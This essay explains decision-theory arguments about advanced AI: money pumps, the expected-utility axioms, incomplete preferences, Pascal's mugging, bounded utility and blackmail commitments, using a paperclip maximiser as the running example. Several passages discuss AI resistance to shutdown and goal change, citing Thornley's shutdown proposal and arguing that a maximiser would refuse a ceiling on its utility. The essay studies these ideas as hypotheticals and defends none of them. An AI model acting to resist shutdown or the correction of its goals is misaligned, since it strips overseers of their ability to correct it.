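The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a similar pump, with a fee of one penny per swap, and points out a serious flaw in this simple form of the argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) explains how an agent can avoid the pump by looking ahead. A machine that knows all three offers in advance can work backwards from the last. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with press A and fewer paperclips. It would rather have C, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second. It has given up one paperclip for a press it prefers, as in an ordinary purchase.

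Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight leads the machine into the loss. The machine still owns A, and the trader announces his plan:

1. The machine can pay one paperclip, and he will go away.
2. If it refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, free of charge.
3. If it refuses that too, he will offer C in exchange for A, also free.

If the machine reached the third offer, it would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the machine would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and keeping A for a fee of one paperclip. The machine prefers A even with the fee, so it pays to keep a press it already owned and could have kept by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer version that costs the victim more than a million dollars.

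### Four axioms and a theorem

Circular preferences are one way of breaking the rules of expected utility theory. The rules are usually stated as four axioms about an agent's preferences between options, which may be gambles:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
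- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a sure B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers the sure B when that chance is low enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem because it shows that a utility function can represent a pattern of preferences.

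An agent's choices determine its utilities. Suppose the possible outcomes are no paperclips, 400,000 and 1,000,000, and give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Now offer the agent either a sure 400,000 or a gamble that yields a million or nothing. The utility of 400,000 is the chance of a million at which the agent would be indifferent between the two. For the paperclip maximiser this is 0.4, since its utility is linear in paperclips. A more cautious machine might require a 70% chance, which would make the utility 0.7, and it would still satisfy the axioms, as the maximiser does.

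The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) points out that it doesn't mention losses either, though some writers on AI cite it as if it did. To show that breaking an axiom can lead to a loss, one needs a money pump for that axiom, and each pump relies on its own assumptions.

The pump for independence works on a machine that prefers press A to press B, but prefers a ticket that gives B on heads and C on tails to one that gives A on heads and C on tails. These preferences break the axiom. The machine holds the ticket it prefers. A trader says that unless it gives him one paperclip, he will offer it A in exchange for B if the coin lands heads. The machine knows it would accept, which would in effect turn its ticket into the one it likes less, so it gives him the paperclip. However the coin falls, it ends up with one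 paperclip fewer than if it had refused both offers.

### From sure losses to expected utility

Omohundro describes a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky quotes this example in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and adds one in which the preferences aren't obviously circular. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with.

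Alice bought oranges for four apples each and sold them for two or three. If she had put any single value on an orange, she would have rejected at least one of these trades. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Apart from complications such as purchases too large for the remaining budget, the administrator must spend as though every life had the same price, even if he has no such price in mind. Otherwise, he could save more people by moving money from one purchase to another.

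Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation to achieve. He adds that if a powerful AI still made circular choices because a problem was too hard for it, people probably couldn't detect this either, so the AI would look consistent to them.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined this argument in 2023 by dividing it into three premises:

1. An agent that breaks any of the four axioms can be led into a sure loss.
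2. Advanced AI will not be open to such losses.
3. Knowing that an AI behaves as an expected utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

He rejects all three, though he thinks that something weaker than each may be true.

### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

The first premise fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Bales considers an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will never accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of getting A instead of B. Suppose also that it prefers A minus a penny to B. Then, for every probability *p* below 1,

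A ≻ A minus a penny ≻ B ≻ a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise

where ≻ means "is preferred to". An agent holding the gamble will therefore give up a penny to be sure of A. It will pay this penny to remove a 10% risk of C, or a 1% risk, or a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This may look foolish, but it is not a sure loss, because each time the agent gets rid of a real risk.

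Suppose a factory will make a million paperclips. The paperclip maximiser will give up one paperclip to remove a risk of losing the factory only if that risk is greater than one in a million.

Gustafsson agrees that this is only "almost" a money-pump argument, but he still finds it irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small benefit. Bales is less sure that an advanced AI would avoid such payments. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay something to reduce any chance of it, however small. A swindler couldn't necessarily profit from this, because the AI would still have to consider whether spending the money elsewhere would reduce the risk more. Promises of vast payoffs at tiny odds raise the same problem.

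Designers might even want an AI to break continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a robot for which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over its other tasks. Obeying is worth infinitely more than any gain on those tasks, whereas with ordinary utilities a large enough gain could outweigh the instruction.

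Bales notes that mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, so we could drop continuity. But these models rule out less behaviour, so they might tell us little about AI. We could instead keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that no sure-loss argument supports it.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The sharpest dispute is about completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two outcomes. The paperclip maximiser can do this by counting paperclips, but a machine with a vaguer goal might not be able to. Suppose that the machine's designers gave it both a strict and a loose reading of "paperclip", and that it refuses to weigh one against the other. It prefers one option to another only if the first is better on one reading and no worse on the other. The machine owns 1,000 ordinary paperclips, and a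 trader has 20,000 miniature ones that can't hold paper. It prefers neither set, because the ordinary clips are better on the strict reading and the miniature ones are better on the loose reading.

Philosophers call this a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. An indifferent machine would prefer whichever option gained one extra paperclip, but this machine still has no preference, because 1,001 ordinary clips are worse than 20,000 miniature ones on the loose reading. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might not find the choice any easier if a dollar were added to the egg.

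The trader can try to exploit the gap. He offers the miniature clips for the 1,000 ordinary ones, then offers 999 ordinary clips for the miniature ones. Neither swap goes against the machine's preferences, but if it accepts both, it has lost a paperclip for nothing. But the machine can refuse, since refusing wouldn't go against its preferences either.

Thornley's solution is a rule that an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the machine follows this rule, it will not accept 999 ordinary clips after giving up 1,000. It keeps the miniature clips and has lost nothing by its own standard, because it never preferred the ordinary clips to them. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness.

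He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

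Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should ignore options it has turned down. When the trader offers 999 ordinary clips, the original 1,000 are gone, and regretting them is like refusing to write off a sunk cost. On this view, the machine should compare only the 999 ordinary clips with the 20,000 miniature ones. It has no preference between them, so it can't rule out that it will accept the offer.

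He then builds a pump that exploits this uncertainty. The machine again owns 1,000 ordinary clips, and it knows that the trader will make four offers in turn, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay one clip, and the trader leaves.
2. Pay two clips, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap all 1,000 for 20,000 miniature clips.
4. Swap all 1,000 for 19,999 miniature clips.

The machine might accept or refuse the fourth offer. It therefore accepts the third, because refusing could leave it with 19,999 miniature clips instead of 20,000 and could not lead to anything it prefers to 20,000. At the second offer, it has no preference between giving up two clips and going on to get the miniature ones, so it might do either. At the first, it gives up one clip to avoid any chance of giving up two, although it could have kept all 1,000 by refusing every offer.

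A machine that followed Thornley's rule would not need to pay. If it had refused to pay one clip, it would not pay two, and if it had turned down 20,000 miniature clips, it would not accept 19,999. It would end up with either 1,000 ordinary clips or 20,000 miniature ones, and it prefers neither to the other. Thornley and Gustafsson therefore disagree about whether an agent may take its past choices into account. Gustafsson considers a version of this policy in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to, and finds it hard to see why abandoning the plan would be irrational.

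Thornley can largely avoid that objection because he is asking what advanced AI systems will do, whereas Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires. A machine that can remember what it turned down and act accordingly avoids the loss, even if a philosopher would call its reason a bad one. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If gaps in preferences are allowed, those arguments no longer show that an advanced AI must satisfy the other axioms, although the money pump against circular preferences still works.

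Thornley says that Omohundro, too, overlooked completeness and continuity in his original 2007 derivation. Thornley thinks this derivation is the source of the claim that only expected utility maximisers are safe from exploitation.

Others have also argued that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still choose well over time. Bradley reaches that conclusion in *Pick the sugar* from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) formally states a rule similar to Thornley's. The agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and chooses one that no other such plan would have beaten earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain how events will turn out.

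Petersen proves that the rule never fills in all the gaps in the agent's preferences. This was in doubt because each option the agent turns down limits what it can choose later, so after enough choices it might behave just like an agent with complete preferences. If no unforeseen options appear, none of the gaps close, and if some do appear, there is a permanent limit on how many can close. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay to water.

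By contrast, Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why not subagents* that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them, by committing in advance to make certain trades with certain probabilities. Thornley's rule requires an agent to look ahead, which a real agent will sometimes fail to do. Thornley replied with the example of a short-sighted agent that chooses A, unaware that B would have led to an offer of something better than A. The agent has missed a gain, but since it can't see what it missed, it has no obvious reason to change its preferences.

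The dispute matters to designers because Thornley wants to use gaps in an AI's preferences to build AI that doesn't resist being switched off. An agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer working life would have less reason to resist. The AI's values matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably also care whether it tries to avoid orders that express them.

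Bales suspects that the sure-loss argument for completeness succeeds for his own purposes, though he doesn't defend this at length. He wants to model how an AI behaves, whereas Thornley asks whether it really decides by maximising expected utility, and the difference could matter. If the machine gave up 1,000 ordinary clips for the miniature ones and then refused to trade them back for 999, its behaviour would be consistent with complete preferences. But an observer would be wrong to conclude that it had always preferred the miniature clips. Bales's case against the first premise doesn't depend on whether the sure-loss argument succeeds, because the gap at continuity is enough.

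### What consistency costs and what it buys

There is a plausible argument for the second premise, that advanced AI will not be open to sure losses. Developers work to make AI more capable, companies keep the systems that perform best, and AI increasingly helps to improve its successors. If being open to sure losses makes a system less capable, these processes should tend to remove the weakness.

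Bales answers that competition has not removed circular preferences from human institutions. Company boards operate in highly competitive markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can make a board's preferences circular even when every director's are consistent. The machine at the start of this section chose its presses in the same way, preferring whichever press was better on most of three criteria: speed, thrift and durability. Democracies can go in circles too, as one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z and the one after that Z to X. Presumably voting has benefits that outweigh the risk, or nobody exploits the circles often enough to matter.

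More intelligence might even make consistency harder, because a mind that notices more differences between things has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms.

Immunity to money pumps is also less useful than it seems, because a vulnerable machine loses only if a real trader exploits it. That trader would have to know the machine's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. If the machine has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone who can get that mineral can profit from them.

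Consistency also doesn't protect an agent from being exploited in ways other than money pumps. Fraudsters use false information, some employers take advantage of workers who have no better choice, and nations threaten each other with force. These methods all work on agents whose preferences satisfy every axiom. The stranger's forged video of a steel-saving press could make the paperclip maximiser lose 50,000 paperclips even if its preferences are consistent.

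Consistency takes effort that an AI could put into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better, which would protect it from a different kind of loss. Exact consistency may also be impossible to compute. A machine that describes the world with 50 yes-or-no facts has to deal with 2⁵⁰ possible situations, or about a million billion. With ten facts there are only 1,024, but the machine then ignores almost everything about the world. Bales thinks an AI could still approximate expected utility maximisation, or follow it only in the situations it is most likely to meet.

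The third problem arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers press A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it must leave out one of these preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the AI would see as paying to make things worse, because it prefers C. The AI therefore has a reason to pass on its inconsistency, much as a machine with a consistent goal has a reason to pass on that goal.

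Some pressure towards consistency remains. An AI that trades with thousands of strangers a day will probably meet one who discovers a circle in its preferences, and its owners will then want to remove the circle. But a circle among options that nobody will ever offer can remain indefinitely. Bales draws the weaker conclusion that AI will come closer to expected utility maximisation than it otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Experiments can test how close language models have come.

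### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even a perfectly consistent AI might be hard to predict. Bales argues that the third premise fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. He imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump, since the agent ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies. But it may have liked bananas best at the first trade, carrots at the second and apples at the third, in which case each penny bought what it wanted at the time.

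The same trick works for any series of actions, because we can define a utility function that gives 1 to performing exactly those actions and 0 to anything else. A machine that bends wires and a machine that drops them on the floor would then both be maximising their expected utility. Choosing suitable beliefs for the machine can have a similar effect. If the machine with the three presses believed that every swap would bring it a thousand paperclips by luck, it would expect to gain by giving up one paperclip per swap.

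Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one got something through a money pump, so an agent can't escape the charge of inconsistency by claiming to enjoy the swaps. This restores the force of money pumps as arguments about rationality. But to predict what an AI will do, we need to know what it actually cares about, even if Gustafsson would call that irrational.

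We can predict that the paperclip maximiser will refuse to pay for a circular series of swaps, because its utility depends on paperclips and how long they last, not on the order in which it owned its presses. We know much less about the goal of an AI if that goal emerged from training. Bales suggests studying present training methods for clues, or assuming that the AI's utility function will be fairly simple. If it valued every chess game won, for example, with no limit on when or where, one could argue that it would want to survive and acquire resources. But that prediction relies on an assumption about the AI's goal, and the axioms leave the goal entirely open.

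## Tiny chances of enormous numbers of paperclips

This time the stranger asks the machine for 5 paperclips and promises to come back tomorrow with *N* of them. If the machine thinks he will keep his word with probability *p*, paying changes its expected number of paperclips by

p × N − 5

so it pays whenever p × N is more than 5. Suppose it puts the chance at one in a trillion. A promise of a trillion paperclips is then worth one paperclip, and it refuses. He raises his promise to a thousand trillion. If the machine's probability stays the same, the promise is now worth 1,000 paperclips, and it pays. No money pump would work on this machine, and its arithmetic is correct. The stranger could just as well have asked for the whole factory, because he can always name a larger *N*.

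### Where the mugging came from

Yudkowsky named this ploy in his 2007 blog post *Pascal’s Mugging*. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

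Such numbers are enormous but easy to describe, which causes trouble for Solomonoff induction, a standard theory of learning. It gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability, and measures simplicity by the length of the computer program needed to describe them. Each extra bit halves the probability. If another arrow takes eight more bits, the mugger's claim becomes 256 times less likely, while the number of people at stake grows by a factor too large to write out.

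The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of eternal life in heaven justifies believing in God. Yudkowsky thinks the wager is easy to answer, because for every god who rewards belief we can imagine another who punishes it, so the infinite payoffs cancel out. But finite payoffs don't necessarily cancel. One reader objected that the mugger might just as well kill the people if he got the money. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. However small that difference is, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 makes it outweigh everything else.

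*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has magical powers and will use them to keep his promise. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, for a wallet worth one. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

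Most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would lack that instinct, because it would have no way, apart from the calculation itself, to recognise that the answer was absurd. He had no satisfactory solution, and wrote that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

### Doubling until nothing is left

The odds needn't be tiny at the start. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth really doubled the value. Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously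 valuable existence."

Suppose the stranger offers the machine the same game with its paperclips. Each round multiplies its expected stock by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds played | Expected stock | Chance of having any paperclips | Stock if it has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 times the start | 51% | 2 times the start |
| 10 | 1.22 times | 0.12% | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 7.24 times | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ times |

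After 100 rounds, the machine will almost certainly have nothing. Whether it has made a mistake depends on its goal. *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends taking the bet if the prize really is slightly more than double everything the agent values. People may find this hard to accept because two Earths don't seem to them twice as good as one. But to the paperclip maximiser, twice as many paperclips are worth exactly twice as much. If the stranger offers only 100 rounds, playing them all is the best choice by the machine's own goal.

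People often defend maximising expected utility by arguing that gains and losses average out in the long run. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that this defence fails here. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years, 20 million times in all. Tails means fifty years of torment for everyone on Earth. If heads ever comes up, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but the chance of that is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Pascal accepts every time, and even over this long run the result is almost certainly a billion years of torment.

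The machine's position is worse if the game has no last round. An agent that never stops playing loses everything with probability 1. It can work this out beforehand, so it should plan to stop at some point. But whatever round it picks, stopping one round later has a higher expected value, which leaves it with no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same problem, a utility function for which an agent should eventually take a particular action but always does better by waiting one more step.

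### When every option looks infinitely good

The machine could also get into trouble without a stranger, because it can think of vast payoffs itself. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, studied an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with what it has seen. He proved that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the sums that define its expected utilities don't converge to a finite value.

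The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink:

1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first *n* prints before it halts. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that prints a number, there is a hypothesis on which the agent's next action yields at least that much utility.
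3. De Blanc assumes that some computable function sets a minimum for the probability of each hypothesis. The probabilities therefore can't shrink fast enough to keep up with B.
4. Infinitely many hypotheses then have a utility greater than 1 divided by their probability. Each adds more than 1 to the size of the terms in the sum, so the sum can't converge.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. Since there can't be fewer than zero paperclips, a machine that counted them in this way would get infinity for everything. Running the factory, melting it down and paying the stranger would all look equally good.

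The theorem covers only utility functions that depend on the agent's perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The paperclip maximiser cares about actual paperclips, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, though he thinks it may be possible to extend the argument. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, points out that expected utility stays finite if the agent has a finite set of possible perceptions, as a machine with a digital camera would. Her model also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither limit stops the mugging, because a finite payoff can still be vast.

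Unlimited utility also strains the idea that the maximiser is perfectly consistent. It satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory for gambles with finitely many outcomes. In the St Petersburg gamble, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 paperclips if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize:

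½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that this gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. If the machine learned that its ticket had won 1,024 paperclips, it would swap them for a new ticket, and it would do the same whatever it had won. It knows this before it learns the result, even though the two tickets are equally good at that point. Kosonen argues that the standard axioms require utility to have a limit.

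In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil then offers a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. To avoid ending up with such a ticket, a person must either refuse some trade that offers vastly more for a tiny increase in risk, or give up transitivity, which would expose them to money pumps.

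### Putting a ceiling on utility

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function, one with an upper limit, perhaps the simplest solution. The designers could give the machine this function of the number of paperclips, *n*:

u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000)

It rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. A machine with a million paperclips has a utility of 0.5. Giving the stranger 5 of them would cost it about 0.00000125, and no promise could raise its utility by more than 0.5. It therefore pays only if

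p > 0.00000125 / 0.5 = 0.0000025

or one chance in 400,000. If it thinks the stranger's chance of delivering is one in a trillion, he can name any number he likes and get nothing. The function also puts an end to the doubling game. The machine plays while it has fewer than about 20,400 paperclips and then stops.

The ceiling has to be low enough to protect the machine. If the designers replaced the million in the formula with 10³⁰, the machine would pay at odds of about 5 in 10³⁰. But a low ceiling makes it extremely cautious once it has plenty. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with years of happy life, but it also applies to paperclips. Suppose a machine with the original function has no paperclips yet and must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first yields 10 billion paperclips on heads and 101 on tails. The second yields 10⁸⁰ on heads and none on tails. The machine chooses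 the first, because increasing the heads prize from 10 billion to 10⁸⁰ is worth less to it than getting 101 paperclips on tails.

Its choices would also depend on paperclips it can't affect. If it learned that a distant galaxy contained a trillion of them, it would place almost no value on the paperclips its own factory could make.

Very unlikely possibilities can still decide what the machine does. Suppose its records show a trillion paperclips, but it estimates a one in 100 million chance that the records are false and it has none. It can either protect a million of the recorded paperclips from rust or make a thousand new ones. Protecting the million adds only about 10⁻¹² to its utility, because it already has so many. Making the thousand would add about 0.001 if the records were false. Multiplied by the chance of that, the gain is about 10⁻¹¹, ten times as much, so the machine makes the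 new ones and lets the million rust. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in which the people of a utopia neglect one another's welfare because of an unlikely conspiracy theory about their history.

### Making larger promises less likely

The machine might keep its linear goal but doubt larger promises more. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first. He thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will bring 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that would make any sum equally easy to deliver.

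Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 1/N to any promise of N paperclips being kept. Every promise is then worth exactly one paperclip, so the machine never gives up 5 paperclips for one. But the stranger can do a conjuring trick that is ten times as likely if he has magical powers as if he doesn't. This raises the probability to about 10/N and the value of the promise to about 10 paperclips, so the machine hands over the 5. If it starts from 1/N² instead, he needs evidence that favours his claim by more than 5N to one. For a large N he is unlikely to find such evidence, but so is an engineer with a real invention that would make N paperclips.

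The machine would also need some reason to think that these probabilities are right. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a great deal of computation. This would solve the problem, but he suspected it was the wrong way to judge hypotheses, because it would favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computation than real galaxies. The economist Robin Hanson replied with a narrower penalty, based on the idea that the more people are at stake, the less likely a random stranger is to control what happens to them.

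De Blanc's theorem shows that if utility is computable and has no limit, no set of probabilities that meets his assumptions can shrink fast enough. For such penalties to work, the machine would have to rule out some computable hypotheses altogether or make their probabilities smaller than any computable function allows. It might then be unable to recognise a real, vast opportunity.

### Ignoring small chances

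*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues for ignoring chances below some threshold, but acknowledges that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of one in a million, the machine would ignore a stranger who had a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering the promised paperclips.

A simple version of this rule fails because any outcome becomes unlikely if one describes it in enough detail. Every exact number of paperclips that the factory could make next year, such as 41,382,907, may have a chance of less than one in a million, and the machine can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties.

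This still produces odd choices near the threshold. The machine would choose a 1.01-in-a-million chance of one paperclip over a 0.99-in-a-million chance of 10⁸⁰. The stranger also has a clearer target, because he only has to persuade the machine to raise its estimate from just below one in a million to just above it.

Small risks also add up. If the factory has two million bolts, and each one left loose carries a separate one-in-two-million risk of destroying it, a machine that considers the bolts one at a time will tighten none of them, and the factory will have about a 63% chance of being destroyed. Similarly, the rule will never stop a machine that judges the doubling game round by round, since 51% is far above any sensible threshold. A machine that applied the simple rule to the whole game would stop after 20 rounds, with about a 1.4-in-a-million chance of having any paperclips.

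Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that rounding small probabilities down to zero violates independence and continuity, and that traders can exploit an agent that does this. If the machine rounded down to escape the mugger, it would therefore expose itself to money pumps again.

### Looking for a better long shot

Even an agent that cares about vast payoffs at tiny odds doesn't have to pay a stranger who promises it infinite value in return for £100. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the stranger may well be lying, so there is probably a better way to pursue infinite value with the money.

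The same reply works for many finite promises. Suppose the machine thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the stranger will deliver *N* paperclips, and one in 10¹⁵ that spending 5 paperclips on physics research will lead to *N*. Research is then 100,000 times as good a use of the 5 paperclips, so the machine refuses the stranger. He could promise a number that he thinks no research could produce, but the machine may still give research a small chance of producing that many, and his word is poor evidence that his chance is better.

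This protects the machine from the swindler, but it could still pursue long shots of its own. By the same calculation, it should close the factory and spend all its steel on the research, which will almost certainly fail. Its designers would see that it had stopped making paperclips to pursue something that looked impossible. It would still be doing the right thing by its own goal, provided that its probabilities were right and the expected values were finite and so could be compared.

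A more intelligent AI would estimate those probabilities more accurately. It would know more about how often such strangers lie, see through more conjuring tricks and find better uses for 5 paperclips. But it would also think of more ways in which an enormous number of paperclips might depend on what it does next, and because its goal is linear, it would multiply the probability of each by the full number at stake.

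The maximiser also wouldn't adopt a ceiling on its utility to protect itself. It would judge that change by its present goal, as it judged the offer to make it want staples, and a machine that stopped valuing extra paperclips after the first few million could be expected to make fewer of them. If its designers want a ceiling, they have to build it in before they switch the machine on.

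## Threats against what it values

A blackmailer has got hold of 1,000 of the machine's paperclips and will melt them unless it pays him 50. The machine believes that he will return them if it pays, and that there is a 20% chance he will carry out the threat if it refuses. Paying costs 50 paperclips. Refusing costs, on average,

0.2 × 1,000 = 200

so a machine that looks only at this one threat pays. The blackmailer has no use for melted paperclips. He threatens them only because he knows that the machine wants them, and he would find it much harder to blackmail a machine whose goal was secret.

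Other blackmailers may hear about the payment. Suppose a reputation for paying attracts ten such threats, and a reputation for refusing attracts one. An agent that always pays then loses 10 × 50 = 500 paperclips, while one that always refuses loses 200 on average. With these losses per threat, refusing is better whenever payers attract more than four times as many threats as refusers.

The machine can work this out by ordinary expected utility. If paying today will bring nine more blackmailers, it counts their demands as part of the loss from paying. Kokotajlo (2019) observes in *The Commitment Races problem* that even an agent that cares only about consequences won't give its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it expects this to invite much more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, reputation may not change the decision. Suppose the blackmailer threatens a factory that will make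 a million paperclips, and asks for 1,000. The machine loses 200,000 on average if it refuses, so it pays unless it expects to lose more than 199,000 paperclips to later threats that the payment invites.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a human example. Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and considers blackmailing him. If he refused and exposed her as a blackmailer, both would suffer, so he would do better to pay. Because she knows this, she has a reason to blackmail him. If she thought he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would not blackmail him.

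### Making a refusal believable

An agent can get this advantage without being irrational. Pruss (2015) argues that even a perfectly rational agent may have reason to set up punishments for itself to avoid blackmail. The paperclip maximiser could deposit 160 paperclips with somebody who will melt them if it ever pays a blackmailer. It would then lose 50 + 160 = 210 paperclips by paying, more than the 200 it expects to lose by refusing. It would refuse even if it considered only the present threat, and its goal would be unchanged.

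The deposit deters blackmailers only if they know about it and believe it is real. With the same figures as before, the machine's total losses are:

| What the machine does | What blackmailers believe | Threats | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | It pays | 10 | 500 |
| Refuses | It refuses | 1 | 200 |
| Refuses | It pays | 10 | 2,000 |
| Pays | It refuses | 1 | 50 |

A secret commitment to refuse is the worst of these options, because the machine refuses every threat but still receives as many as an agent that pays. A false reputation for refusing is the best option, so blackmailers have good reason to doubt any agent that merely announces that it never pays. To convince them, the machine might have to let them inspect the deposit or its own code.

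The blackmailer has a similar problem. Once the machine has refused, melting the paperclips uses up his fuel and gains him nothing, which may be why the machine thinks he is unlikely to do it. If he could bind himself to carry out the threat, the machine would lose the full 1,000 by refusing, so it would pay him and lose its deposit as well. Each side therefore wants to bind itself before the other does.

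### When both sides commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same, in which case they crash.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are in this position over a deposit of steel. We can read the payoffs in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, as thousands of tonnes. If both back down, each gets 3. If only one backs down, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both stand firm, each loses 9.

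Assume that both would back down if neither had made a commitment. Let *q* be the probability that the rival has already bound itself to stand firm, without the machine having noticed. The machine can bind itself now or wait to see what the rival has done:

Commit now: (1 − q) × 5 + q × (−9) = 5 − 14q

Wait: (1 − q) × 3 + q × 1 = 3 − 2q

Committing now is better if *q* is below one in six. But if both machines reason this way and both estimate *q* to be that low, they both commit and each loses 9.

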